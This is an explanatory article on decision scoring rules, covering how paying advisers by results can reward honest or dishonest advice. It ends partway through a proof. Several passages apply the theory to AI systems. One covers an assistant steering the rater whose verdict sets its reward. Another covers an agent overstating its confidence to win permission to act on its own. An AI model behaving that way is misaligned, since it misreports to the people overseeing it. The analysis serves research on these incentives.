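# Decision scoring rules: how to reward advisers so that decision makers get honest advice

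## What problem does paying an adviser by results have to solve?

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying someone who gives advice. A decision maker has several possible actions, asks an adviser what to do or what to expect, takes one action and observes its outcome. The formula, which both sides know in advance, determines the payment from the adviser's report and that outcome. Economists and computer scientists study these rules to find which payments make honesty the adviser's best choice. They call such payments incentive-compatible, and they usually call the decision maker the "principal" and the adviser the "expert" or "agent". The subject grew out of the scoring of weather forecasts and takes most of its mathematics from there.

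*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a typical case in which a firm facing a major strategic decision hires an expert who knows more than the firm but is still uncertain how each option would turn out. The firm can base the expert's pay on the report and on what happens afterwards, but not on what would have happened under a different choice, because nobody will observe that.

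In the smallest version of this case, the decision maker can fund project A or project B, but not both. A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, and only the adviser knows these numbers. Success is worth 1 to the decision maker and failure is worth 0, so A is the better choice. If the decision maker funds A, it sees whether A succeeds but never learns whether B would have succeeded.

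Even here, the result is weak evidence of whether the advice was honest. Honest advice leads to failure half the time, and a dishonest recommendation of B leads to success a quarter of the time, so a decision maker whose project fails can't conclude that the adviser lied. The payment therefore has to encourage honesty beforehand, by ensuring that the adviser expects to earn the most from a truthful report.

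### How a scoring rule rewards an honest forecast

Statisticians solved this problem long ago for forecasts with no decision attached. Weather forecasters first attached rough probabilities to their forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, according to Border's course notes, *Convexity and incentive design*. An American critic objected that the public wanted its forecasts "concisely and in unequivocal terms". Probabilities caught on anyway, which raised the question of how to grade a forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" before a day that stays dry.

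A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to each combination of a reported forecast and an outcome. The number can be treated as a payment in money. Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can calculate the expected score for any report by multiplying the report's score under each outcome by the probability the forecaster really gives to that outcome, then adding the results. A forecaster with belief q who reports p has an expected score of S(p, q) = Σ q(outcome) × S(p, outcome).

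A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, whatever the forecaster believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The difference matters because a rule can be proper without giving the forecaster any reason to be honest. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that always paying the expert $5 is proper, since the expert earns the same whatever they report. Both definitions assume that the forecaster cares only about the average payment, not how much the payment varies.

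The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic or Brier rule, which the meteorological literature owes to Glenn Brier's paper of 1950:

S = 2p(outcome) − Σp²

Here p(outcome) is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the sum adds the squares of all the stated probabilities. The other classic rule is logarithmic, S = ln p(outcome), and dates at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

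Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7. The table shows its expected payment for different reports. The last column is for a tempting rule that pays the forecaster the probability it gave to what happened.

| Stated chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected pay if S = p(outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
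| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.632 | 0.54 |
| **0.7** | 0.82 | 0.02 | **0.58** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.56 | −0.639 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The squares of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 0.58, so the honest report earns 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it doesn't. Its average is therefore 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.58. A forecaster who exaggerates to 0.9 earns 0.16 more if it rains but 0.64 less if it doesn't. In general, reporting r instead of 0.7 lowers this forecaster's average earnings by 2(r − 0.7)².

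That penalty is small for reports near the truth. Saying 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers the score by only 0.02 on average, or $20 if a point is worth $1,000. The decision maker can raise the stakes by multiplying a proper rule by a positive number, and can add a constant to make the payments positive. Both changes leave the rule proper.

The logarithmic rule peaks at 0.7 too, but it has a harsher edge: a forecaster who declares rain certain and is wrong owes an infinite amount. (Chen and colleagues exclude it from their analysis for this reason.)

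The rule in the last column is improper because the forecaster's best report is 1.0. This defect is easy to miss, since it sounds right to pay more for putting more probability on the outcome that occurs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about the rule's counterpart for continuous quantities, which rewards overstating the probability of the most likely values. They also warn that adjustments that look sensible can make a proper rule improper. Meteorologists often adjust a score for how hard the weather was to predict by measuring it against a reference such as the historical average. The resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper.

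The zero-one rule falls between the useful rules and the flat $5. It pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a probability of 0.7 expects a payment of 0.7 from any report above 0.5. The rule therefore gives the forecaster a reason to name the more likely outcome, but not to get its probability right.

### One rule for every convex function

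The Brier and logarithmic rules belong to an infinite family, and Gneiting and Raftery describe all of it. Take a yes-or-no event and draw any convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Convex means that the straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve. Write G′(p) for its slope at p. Then this pair of payments is a proper scoring rule:

- if the event happens, G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p);
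- if it does not, G(p) − pG′(p).

The rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way, apart from some odd cases with infinite payments. Where the curve has a corner, you can use the slope of any line that touches it there from below. G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is p.

For the Brier rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², and its slope is 4p − 2. At p = 0.7, the height is 0.58 and the slope is 0.8. The payments are therefore 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02, as in the table.

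Convexity ensures that the honest report earns the highest expected score. A report of 0.7 earns 0.02 if it stays dry and 0.82 if it rains, so its expected score rises in a straight line from 0.02 to 0.82 as the true chance of rain goes from 0 to 1. Every other report gives a different line, and the forecaster wants the one that is highest at its own belief. If the lines are tangents of a convex curve, the highest line at 0.7 is the one that touches the curve there, which is the line for reporting 0.7. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) shows the converse. Under any truthful rule, the honest score is the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, and such an edge is always convex.

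Border notes that John McCarthy, later known as a founder of artificial intelligence, stated a version of this theorem without proof in 1956. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces its later development through Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971 to the general version by Gneiting and Raftery.

The curve's shape means that an honest forecaster expects a higher score when it is more certain, which causes a problem later. Under the Brier rule, it expects 0.50 when its belief is 0.5, 0.58 when it is 0.7, 0.82 when it is 0.9, and 1 when it is certain. These forecasters are all equally honest, but the more certain ones expect the outcome they favor to happen more often, so they expect to lose fewer points to surprises.

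A version of this holds for every proper rule. Because of convexity, learning something never lowers a forecaster's expected score on average. Suppose a forecaster at 0.5 is about to see evidence that will move its forecast to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Its expected score is 0.50 without the evidence and 0.82 with it. McCarthy called his paper "Measures of the value of information".

A forecaster's expected score under the Brier rule doesn't depend on whether the likely outcome is good. Someone who is 90% sure of failure expects the same score as someone who is 90% sure of success. This is harmless when the forecast is about rain.

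### The assumption that advice breaks

All of this depends on an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*).

McCarthy did have decisions in mind. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up of his paper, in which a client pays a weatherman for his probabilities, chooses an action, and receives a payoff that depends on the action and the weather. But the client's action doesn't affect the weather, so once the client has seen the day's weather, he can work out what every rejected action would have earned.

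The adviser can't change the chance that project A or B would succeed if funded. But the adviser's report influences which project the decision maker funds, and so which outcome anyone gets to see. The probability that the funded project succeeds therefore depends on the report. It is 0.5 if the report leads the decision maker to fund A, and 0.25 if it leads them to fund B.

Asking instead how each project would do if it got the money removes that ambiguity. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant, meaning that the forecast does not change the probability in question. They prove that the classical rules can still fail to reward correct forecasts, because the adviser is scored only on the action taken and helps choose it. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish advice from prediction by the adviser's influence over which of several futures comes about. An adviser scored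 by the Brier rule can therefore steer towards an event that earns a good score, which may not be the one that suits the decision maker.

AI training has both kinds of problem. A language model first learns to predict existing text, usually under the logarithmic rule (Frongillo and Kash note that machine-learning researchers call a proper scoring rule a "proper loss"). McCarthy's condition holds here because no prediction can change a text that has already been written. Later the model may serve as an assistant to a rater, a human or another model, who reads its argument or summary and then reaches a verdict. If the trainer computes the reward from that verdict, the assistant has influenced what determines its own reward, and a single run does not show what verdict other help would have produced. The assistant is then in the adviser's position and the rater in the decision maker's. This is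 an inference from the structure of the two problems, not a theorem about scoring rules, and the fit is imperfect because a rater's verdict can be wrong, whereas a project's failure is a fact.

### What the decision maker may want to know

The difficulty of paying for honest advice depends on what the decision maker asks for. They may want only the name of the best action, in this case "fund A". Frongillo and Kash ask why someone deciding whether to take an umbrella should demand a full probability distribution over tomorrow's rainfall. But to recommend an action, the adviser must know what the decision maker wants. That is obvious when the only outcomes are success and failure, but less so when the choice is between a certain modest profit and a chance of a large one.

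The decision maker may also want to know the value of the best action, here 0.5. If funding a project costs 0.4, A is worth funding, but if it costs 0.6, neither project is. The recommendation "A rather than B" is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to decide whether to fund A. The firm in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example therefore asks its expert for both a recommendation and a forecast of the outcome if the firm follows it.

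Or it may want a forecast for each action, in this case 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Chen and colleagues describe these forecasts as a table with one row per action. In their example, a company is told that solar energy has a two-thirds chance of profit and wind a two-fifths chance. With the whole table, the company can apply preferences it never told the adviser about, see how close the choice was, and fall back on the second option if the first becomes impossible. But a table is harder to pay for than a recommendation, because once the company has built the solar plant, no outcome will test what the adviser said about wind.

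## Why does paying for accurate forecasts lead to bad recommendations?

The simplest way to pay an adviser who forecasts every option is to wait for the outcome of the option taken, then score its forecast with a strictly proper rule. The other forecasts earn nothing. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* that this arrangement can pay an adviser to steer the decision maker towards the worse option.

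They use "decision rule" to mean the procedure that turns forecasts into an action. A deterministic rule always picks the same action after the same report. The most natural example, and the one they study most closely, is the max rule, which picks the action with the highest reported chance of success.

### A profitable lie about project A

In the two-project example, A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. The decision maker uses the max rule, and the adviser earns the Brier score of its forecast for the funded project. The table compares three reports.

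| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | True chance of success | Adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 0.25 | 0.490 |

If the adviser reports honestly, the decision maker funds A and the adviser earns 0.5 on average. If the adviser instead understates A's chance of success as 0.2 and reports B's truthfully, the decision maker funds B. The adviser then earns 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 on average, a gain of 0.125, while the decision maker's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Exaggerating B's chance to 0.51 would also get B funded, but the adviser would earn less than by being honest, because the exaggerated forecast would be scored against B's outcome.

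The profitable lie is also very hard to catch, because it concerns A, which never runs. If the adviser told the same lie in a hundred such decisions, about a quarter of the funded projects would succeed, as forecast. A decision maker who checked the adviser's record would find it well calibrated.

For this example, Othman and Sandholm used a logarithmic rule and gave expected scores of 0.70 for honesty and 0.756 for the lie. They used base-10 logarithms and added 1 to each payment. With the natural logarithms of the previous section and nothing added, the scores are −0.693 and −0.562, so the lie still scores higher.

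This assumes that the adviser knows the decision rule and cares only about its average payment. A conscientious adviser might recommend A anyway, but it would lose money by doing so.

The Brier rule causes trouble only in some cases. An honest forecast of p earns 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)² on average, so the adviser wants the decision maker to fund the project whose chance of success is farthest from 0.5. If the chances are 0.9 and 0.7, the honest scores are 0.82 and 0.58, and the adviser prefers the better project. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, the scores are 0.52 and 0.82, and the adviser prefers the worse one. With two projects, the adviser gains from misleading the decision maker exactly when the two chances of success add up to less than 1. The danger is therefore greatest when every project is unlikely to succeed, but it also exists when one project is good and another is nearly hopeless. A project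 with a 1% chance of success has an honest score of 0.98, against 0.905 for a project with a 95% chance.

Recommendations go wrong because of the convex curve from the previous section. That curve keeps the adviser's forecasts honest, but once the adviser can influence the choice of action, it also determines which action the adviser wants. Chen and colleagues use this fact in their analysis of recommendations, in which an adviser paid by a proper rule recommends the action whose honest forecast has the highest expected score.

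### Why no payment can test every forecast

Othman and Sandholm's first theorem shows that if the decision rule is deterministic, no payment formula, even one that takes the forecasts for both projects into account, is strictly proper for the whole set of forecasts. This leaves open whether such a formula could meet a weaker standard.

Suppose two advisers, Ann and Ben, agree that A has a 0.5 chance of success. Ann gives B a 0.25 chance, and Ben gives it a 0.1 chance. The decision maker will fund A after either honest report. Let x be the average payment for Ann's report when A succeeds half the time, and y the average payment for Ben's.

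1. Ann expects x if she reports her own belief and y if she reports Ben's. Strict properness requires x to be greater than y.
2. Ben faces the same two amounts, because he agrees with Ann about the only project that will run. For him, strict properness requires y to be greater than x.
3. Both can't be true, so no formula strictly rewards both of them for honesty.

The argument needs two beliefs that lead to the same action and differ only about the rejected action. Such a pair exists for every deterministic rule. For example, if each of two projects could have a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of success, there are nine possible beliefs, and the rule must pick the same project for at least five of them. Those five beliefs can give that project only three different chances of success, so at least two of them agree about it and differ only about the other project.

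*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the result to some rules that choose actions partly at random. If a rule gives some actions zero probability, and the forecasts for those actions can change without affecting the choice, then no payment is strictly proper for it either.

### Settling for the truth about the action taken

A decision maker can live with this. It mainly needs the right project and a true forecast for that project, and it may not mind a careless forecast for a project it was never going to fund. Othman and Sandholm therefore define a weaker standard, quasi-strict properness. In Chen and Kash's version, a payment meets the standard for a given decision rule if:

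- the honest report earns at least as much, on average, as any other report;
- it earns strictly more than any report that misstates the forecast for the action the decision maker then takes.

(Chen and Kash changed the original wording because it mishandled ties. If A and B both have a 0.5 chance, an adviser who reports 0.4 for A sends the money to B, describes B correctly and loses nothing.)

The Brier rule fails this test under the max rule because the adviser earned more by understating A than by reporting honestly.

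An adviser who forecasts p for the funded project is paid f(p) if the project succeeds and g(p) if it fails. If the forecast is honest, the adviser's expected payment is h(p) = p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). Suppose project A has a chance a of succeeding and project B has a lower chance, b. If the adviser forecasts both honestly, A gets funded and the adviser expects h(a). But the adviser can always get B funded by forecasting b for B and less than b for A, and then expects h(b). The payments therefore keep the adviser honest only if h(a) is at least as large as h(b).

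This must hold for every pair of chances, so h can never fall as p rises. It can't stay level over any stretch either, because strictly rewarding an accurate forecast for the funded project requires a strictly convex curve, which has no straight stretches. The honest expected score must therefore rise all the way from certain failure to certain success, which is Othman and Sandholm's fifth theorem. The Brier curve breaks this condition because it falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5 before rising back to 1 at p = 1.

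Their sixth theorem, that no symmetric scoring rule can be quasi-strictly proper for the max rule, follows almost immediately. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes nothing. The Brier rule, for example, pays 0.82 both for a forecast of 0.7 before a success and for a forecast of 0.3 before a failure. Under any symmetric rule, the honest score at 0.25 equals the honest score at 0.75, but being quasi-strictly proper for the max rule requires the score at 0.75 to be higher. The theorem therefore excludes both the Brier and logarithmic rules.

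Symmetry makes the classical rules convenient because it lets someone pay for forecasts without saying which outcomes are good. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, stresses this in discussing AI systems that people would use only for predictions. Such a system might forecast the results of each available action while a human makes the choice. Specifying how good every possible outcome would be is hard, so a score that doesn't require it is attractive. By the theorem, anyone who relies on a single predictor and always takes the action that looks best loses this convenience, because the payment formula itself has to favor good outcomes.

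### Correcting for difficulty does not help

One could argue that the Brier rule is unfair to advisers who recommend uncertain projects, and that the decision maker should correct for this by subtracting from each score the amount an honest forecaster would expect at that level of uncertainty. The decision maker would subtract 0.5 from the score for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.625 from the score for a forecast of 0.25, so honest advisers would expect zero from either project.

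However, the correction gives the adviser a reason to misreport its forecast. Suppose the adviser believes the funded project has a 0.7 chance of success. If it says so, its corrected score averages 0.58 − 0.58 = 0. If it says 0.6, it scores 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16 after a success and 0.28 − 0.52 = −0.24 after a failure, an average of 0.04. The adviser does better by understating its confidence because the correction subtracts less from a less confident forecast.

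No other correction of this kind can work. If honest advisers expect the same amount whatever their belief, the curve h is flat, and the construction in the previous section gives a payment that never varies, like the flat $5. Under any proper rule that rewards accuracy, honest advisers must therefore expect more at some beliefs than at others, and the decision maker can only choose which beliefs earn more.

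### Where a decision rule may change its mind

The max rule switches from A to B when the two forecasts are equal. A decision maker might want a different switching point. If A costs more to run, for example, they might fund A only when its chance of success is at least 0.1 higher than B's. Othman and Sandholm prove in their third theorem that such a rule has no quasi-strictly proper payment if payments are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the report never makes the payment for a given outcome jump.

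Forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B lie on the boundary between funding A and funding B. If payments are continuous, the adviser receives f for a success and g for a failure on either side of that boundary. It therefore expects 0.5f + 0.5g if the decision maker funds A and 0.4f + 0.6g if the decision maker funds B, a difference of 0.1 × (f − g). If success pays more than failure, an adviser who believes that A's chance of success is 0.499 will report 0.501 to get A funded. If failure pays more, an adviser who believes that A's chance is 0.501 will report 0.499 to get B funded.

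The temptation disappears only if the two chances are equal or if success and failure pay the same. Equal payments can be harmless at a single point. For example, a Brier forecast of 0.5 earns 0.5 either way. But if payments were equal along a whole boundary, the rule would no longer strictly reward accuracy, so the switch can happen only where the two chances are equal.

An example from Chen and Kash shows why the condition about jumps matters. They construct a quasi-strictly proper payment for the rule "choose the action whose probability is farthest from 0.5", which they call strange. Its honest score is (p − 0.5)², and doubling that and adding 0.5 gives the Brier score. The Brier rule is therefore quasi-strictly proper for a decision maker who wants to fund the project whose outcome is most predictable. This decision maker is indifferent between a 0.75 chance for A and a 0.25 chance for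 B, even though the two chances are far from equal. The theorem does not apply because the payments jump at that point. A success pays 0.875 if the decision maker narrowly favours A and −0.125 if the decision maker narrowly favours B.

The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for the decision maker with the expensive project than it first appears. Unlike the 2010 model, Chen and Kash let the payment depend on the action as well as the outcome. They also note that a decision maker who cares which action it takes can treat the results of different actions as different outcomes. "A succeeds, at A's cost" is then a separate result from "B succeeds", with its own value. But the decision maker can't add a margin to its decision rule without also changing the payments.

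According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Othman and Sandholm found that a decision rule encourages misreporting if it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the choice between A and B not depend on what the adviser says about C. If a good forecast for C tips the decision from A to B, and the decision maker funds B rather than C, no outcome will ever test the forecast for C. The adviser can therefore give whatever forecast for C leads to the option, A or B, that pays it more.

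### More outcomes, stronger pull

The Brier rule can do much worse when a decision has more than two possible outcomes, as most do. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the best action leads to each of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. The adviser recommends one action and forecasts its outcome. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad action.

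Suppose a new product could bring in any whole number of millions from $0 to $9 million, all equally likely, and canceling it would certainly bring in $0. Launching would bring in $4.5 million on average but earn the adviser a score of only 0.1, while canceling would earn a score of 1. If the firm measured profits more finely and distinguished a hundred equally likely levels, the score for launching would drop to 0.01 and the score for canceling would stay at 1, so the adviser would have even more reason to recommend canceling.

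In this version the adviser's only dishonest statement is its recommendation. It doesn't have to say anything false about the options it advises against, and its forecast for the recommended action always comes true.

Hudson likewise describes the general conflict, in which an adviser that maximizes accuracy benefits from steering the decision maker towards more predictable actions. These actions are not necessarily safe. Under the Brier rule, an adviser expects a better score from recommending a gamble that will almost surely fail than from recommending a sound investment with an uncertain return, because the gamble's outcome is easier to predict.

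Favoring good outcomes in the payment solves this problem when there are only two outcomes, but it can't fully solve it when there are more. Imagine three plans whose possible profits are $0, $5 million and $10 million:

- Plan X brings in $5 million for certain.
- Plan Y brings in $0 or $10 million, with equal chances.
- Plan Z brings in $0 with probability 0.25, $5 million with probability 0.5, and $10 million with probability 0.25.

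Plans X, Y and Z all average $5 million, and Z's probabilities lie exactly halfway between X's and Y's. If the payment strictly rewards an accurate forecast of the whole distribution, the expected payment for an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities. The adviser therefore expects to earn less from Z than the average of what X and Y would earn, so at least one of them earns more than Z. If Z is then improved very slightly, it becomes the best plan, but the adviser still expects to earn more by recommending whichever of X and Y pays more.

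Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a payment rule that never gives the adviser a reason to recommend the wrong action can strictly reward the adviser for accurately stating the recommended action's expected value, but not for accurately stating other features of the outcome distribution, such as its variance or the probability of a particular outcome. When the only possible outcomes are success and failure, the rule can reward an accurate forecast of the whole distribution, because the expected value determines it.

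### What the theorems leave possible

The impossibility result applies to symmetric rules with one adviser whose forecasts the decision maker always follows. Relaxing any of these conditions can avoid it. Othman and Sandholm found an asymmetric payment that works with the max rule by paying more for success. Chen and colleagues recover strict rewards for every forecast if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen. Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the deterministic choice but scores two or more advisers against one another.

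*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which studies payments for advice given in ordinary language, treats the deterministic case as a known limit and lists further options. One is to score the adviser on an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision, such as a result that is known before the decision is made.

These remedies all assume that the decision maker controls what the adviser stands to gain. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* considers an AI agent that reports its confidence and may act on its own only if the reported confidence is high enough. The decision maker scores every report against the outcome, but the agent also has a task reward that it gets only if it is allowed to act, which gives it an incentive to overstate its confidence. The decision maker can't rescale the task reward to offset this incentive, because that reward is part of the agent's own goals.

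## Which payments make an adviser recommend the best action?

The simplest payment that works is a fixed share of the result. Suppose success is worth $1 million and the decision maker promises the adviser 1% of whatever the funded project earns. The adviser expects $5,000 from project A, which has a 0.5 chance of success, and $2,500 from project B, which has a 0.25 chance, so it recommends A. Anything that raises the decision maker's average result also raises the adviser's average pay, so the same promise works for any number of actions and outcomes.

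A fixed share gets the decision maker an honest recommendation but gives the adviser no reason to forecast accurately. The forecast doesn't enter the formula, so the adviser earns the same whether it says that A's chance of success is 0.5 or 0.9.

The share also has to cover everything the decision maker cares about. Suppose each project costs $600,000 to run. A brings in only $500,000 on average, so the best choice is to fund neither. An adviser with 1% of the revenue would still recommend A, because the adviser would earn nothing if the decision maker funded neither. An adviser with 1% of the profit would expect to lose $1,000 on A, and so would recommend funding neither.

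Risk causes a similar problem. A firm may prefer a certain $5 million to an even chance of $0 or $12 million, although the gamble brings in $6 million on average. An adviser with a share of the profit would recommend the gamble. To prevent this, the firm has to pay the adviser in proportion to its utility, a number assigned to each profit so that the firm wants to maximize the average. For example, if its utility is the square root of the profit in millions, the certain profit has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an average utility of 1.73. From here on, a share pays the adviser a fixed amount per unit of the decision maker's utility.

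All of this assumes the adviser wants to maximize its average pay. An adviser that dislikes risk may recommend a safer action than the decision maker wants, even if it holds a share. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the adviser's possible reward is fairly small.

### Selling shares at a rising price

Othman and Sandholm found a payment for the two-outcome case that rewards both the right recommendation and an accurate forecast. If the adviser forecasts a chance of success p for the funded project, it receives:

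- 1 − (1 − p)² if the project succeeds;
- −p² if the project fails.

If y is the utility obtained (1 for a success and 0 for a failure), both amounts equal 2p × y − p². Forecasting p is therefore equivalent to buying 2p shares in the project for a total of p².

If the adviser forecasts a chance p that the funded project will succeed and the true chance is q, the adviser earns 2pq − p² on average, which equals q² − (p − q)². The adviser therefore averages q² with an honest forecast, and any error lowers that average by the square of the error. Because q² increases with q, the adviser also wants the decision maker to fund the project with the better chance of success.

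The next table applies this payment to A and B, with a decision maker who funds whichever project has the higher forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Project funded | Shares bought | Price paid | Adviser's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | A | 1.40 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | A | 0.60 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
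| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 1.02 | 0.2601 | −0.0051 |

Understating A as 0.2 was profitable under the Brier rule, but here it cuts the adviser's expected payment from 0.25 to 0.0625. Recommending B with an honest forecast of 0.25 earns the same 0.0625. Overstating A as 0.7 gets the adviser 0.4 more shares, which cost 0.24 but are worth only 0.20 on average.

The price of each additional fraction of a share rises as the adviser buys more. It starts at almost zero and reaches 0.5 once the adviser holds one share. An adviser who believes that A has a 0.5 chance of success stops there, because buying more would cost more than it is worth. The decision maker can therefore infer the adviser's belief from how much the adviser buys.

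Without scaling, the formula would pay more than the whole project is worth to an adviser who forecasts 0.7. The decision maker can multiply every payment by 0.01 instead. If success is worth $1 million, the adviser then expects $2,500 for honest advice, $400 less for reporting A as 0.7, and $1,875 less for steering the money to B. As with an ordinary scoring rule, the decision maker can also add a constant to keep the payments positive.

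Othman and Sandholm's payment equals half the Brier score, plus one share, minus 0.5. If the adviser forecasts a 0.7 chance of success and the action succeeds, the adviser receives 0.41 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.91.

The added share keeps the adviser from being paid more for failure than for success. The number of shares an adviser effectively holds is its payment for success minus its payment for failure. Under half the Brier rule, that number is 2p − 1, which is negative for any forecast p below 0.5, so the adviser does better if the project fails. One extra share raises the holding to 2p, which is never negative. No fixed number of extra shares can do this for the logarithmic rule, because the adviser's holding under that rule falls without limit as the forecast approaches zero.

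### The formula for every payment that works

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe all the payments that give a single adviser no reason to recommend a worse action or misstate its value, apart from some edge cases. Suppose the adviser recommends an action and reports that its expected utility is m. The decision maker follows the recommendation and obtains utility y. If the decision maker has no private information, the payment must have the form

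s(m, y) = f(m) × (y − m) + ∫ f(z) dz + C

f(m) is the number of shares the adviser holds after reporting m. The integral runs from any fixed starting point up to m, and C is a constant. The number of shares must never be negative and never fall as m rises. Conversely, any f that meets these two conditions gives a payment that works.

If f is a constant c and the integral starts at zero, the terms containing m cancel and leave cy + C, which is a fixed share plus a flat fee. If f(m) = 2m, the integral is m², and the formula becomes 2my − m² + C. This is Othman and Sandholm's payment when C is zero.

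#### Why the payment must follow a straight line

For any given report, the payment must be a straight-line (affine) function of utility. Suppose the firm can choose plan X from the previous section, which earns a certain $5 million, or plan Y, which has an even chance of earning $0 or $10 million. Suppose also that the firm's utility is its profit, and that the adviser honestly reports $5 million for whichever plan it recommends.

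If the firm paid a bonus for hitting the forecast exactly, the adviser would prefer X to Y, and would still prefer X if a small improvement made Y the better plan. A bonus for missing the forecast widely would create the opposite bias. To avoid both biases, the firm must set the payment for $5 million equal to the average of the payments for $0 and $10 million. The same must hold for every other gamble that averages $5 million, so all the payments that can follow this report lie on a straight line when plotted against the outcome.

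The slope of that line is the number of shares. It can't be negative, because the adviser would then profit by recommending the worst action. The firm must also pay the adviser the same amount for outcomes that it values equally, such as a $5 million profit from exports and a $5 million profit from home sales, if it doesn't care where the money comes from.

#### Why the price must rise

Suppose the recommended action's true expected utility is v. Under the formula, the adviser pays z for each share it adds as its report passes z. An adviser who reports more than v buys extra shares at prices above their value, and one who reports less passes up shares priced below their value, so neither gains by misreporting. An honest adviser expects to earn the area under f up to v, plus the constant. Since f is never negative, that area doesn't shrink as v grows, so the adviser has no reason to recommend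 anything worse than the best action.

The two incentives become strict for different reasons. A worse recommendation costs the adviser money if it holds a positive number of shares, and a false value costs it money if the number of shares strictly increases with the report. A fixed share meets only the first condition, while Othman and Sandholm's payment meets both. (Its holding is zero when the forecast is zero, but this is harmless, because an adviser who honestly gives the best project no chance of success has nothing better to recommend.)

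A decision maker can also use a schedule between these two. It could give the adviser one share and offer a second for 0.4. The adviser would buy the second share if it thought the recommended action was worth more than 0.4. The decision maker would get the right recommendation and learn whether its value was above or below 0.4, but not the exact value.

The schedule has to suit the range of possible utilities. If a project could lose 0.6, the adviser might report a negative value, and f(m) = 2m would give the adviser a negative number of shares. f(m) = 2(m + 0.6) would avoid this.

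The decision maker also has to charge the same prices whatever the adviser recommends. Under Othman and Sandholm's payment, the adviser expects 0.25 for recommending A and 0.0625 for recommending B. A discount of 0.2 on shares in B would raise the expected payment for B to 0.2625, so the adviser would recommend B, the worse project. If B costs less to run, the decision maker should include the saving in the utility y instead of discounting the shares.

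#### The connection to ordinary forecasting

The integral in Oesterheld and Conitzer's formula is a convex curve with slope f, like the curves behind ordinary scoring rules. Frongillo and Kash show that the same mathematics works for both advice and forecasts because, for any fixed report, the adviser's expected payment is a linear function of the probabilities it believes. Advice also requires that the curve never slope downwards.

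Othman and Sandholm had already described the smooth payments for the two-outcome case. They required success to pay more than failure, and they fixed the ratio between the rates at which the two payments change with the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that Othman and Sandholm seem to have left out the condition that the payment for success must rise with the forecast.

The omission matters because a payment can meet the two conditions that Othman and Sandholm stated and still discourage honesty. Suppose the adviser receives 2 − 2p + p² for success and p² for failure, where p is the reported chance of success. An adviser who believes that the chance is 0.5 expects 0.75 for reporting 0.5 and 1 for reporting either 0 or 1. The honest forecast has the lowest expected payment of any report. Here f(p) = 2 − 2p, which falls as the forecast rises.

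### Why the adviser can be vague about everything else

The formula uses only the reported expected utility, so the adviser's pay doesn't depend on anything else it says about the outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 3.1, mentioned in the previous section, shows that a more elaborate payment wouldn't help. Suppose the adviser reports a full probability distribution for the recommended action, and the payment never encourages a wrong recommendation. Then the adviser earns the same on average if it reports a false distribution with the same expected utility as the true one.

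Plan Z from the previous section makes the proof short, because it is an equal mixture of X and Y.

1. Honest reports of X, Y and Z must all earn the same average payment, h. If X earned more than Z, the adviser would still prefer X after a tiny improvement to Z. If X earned less than Z, the adviser would still prefer Z after Z had become slightly worse. The same argument applies to Y.
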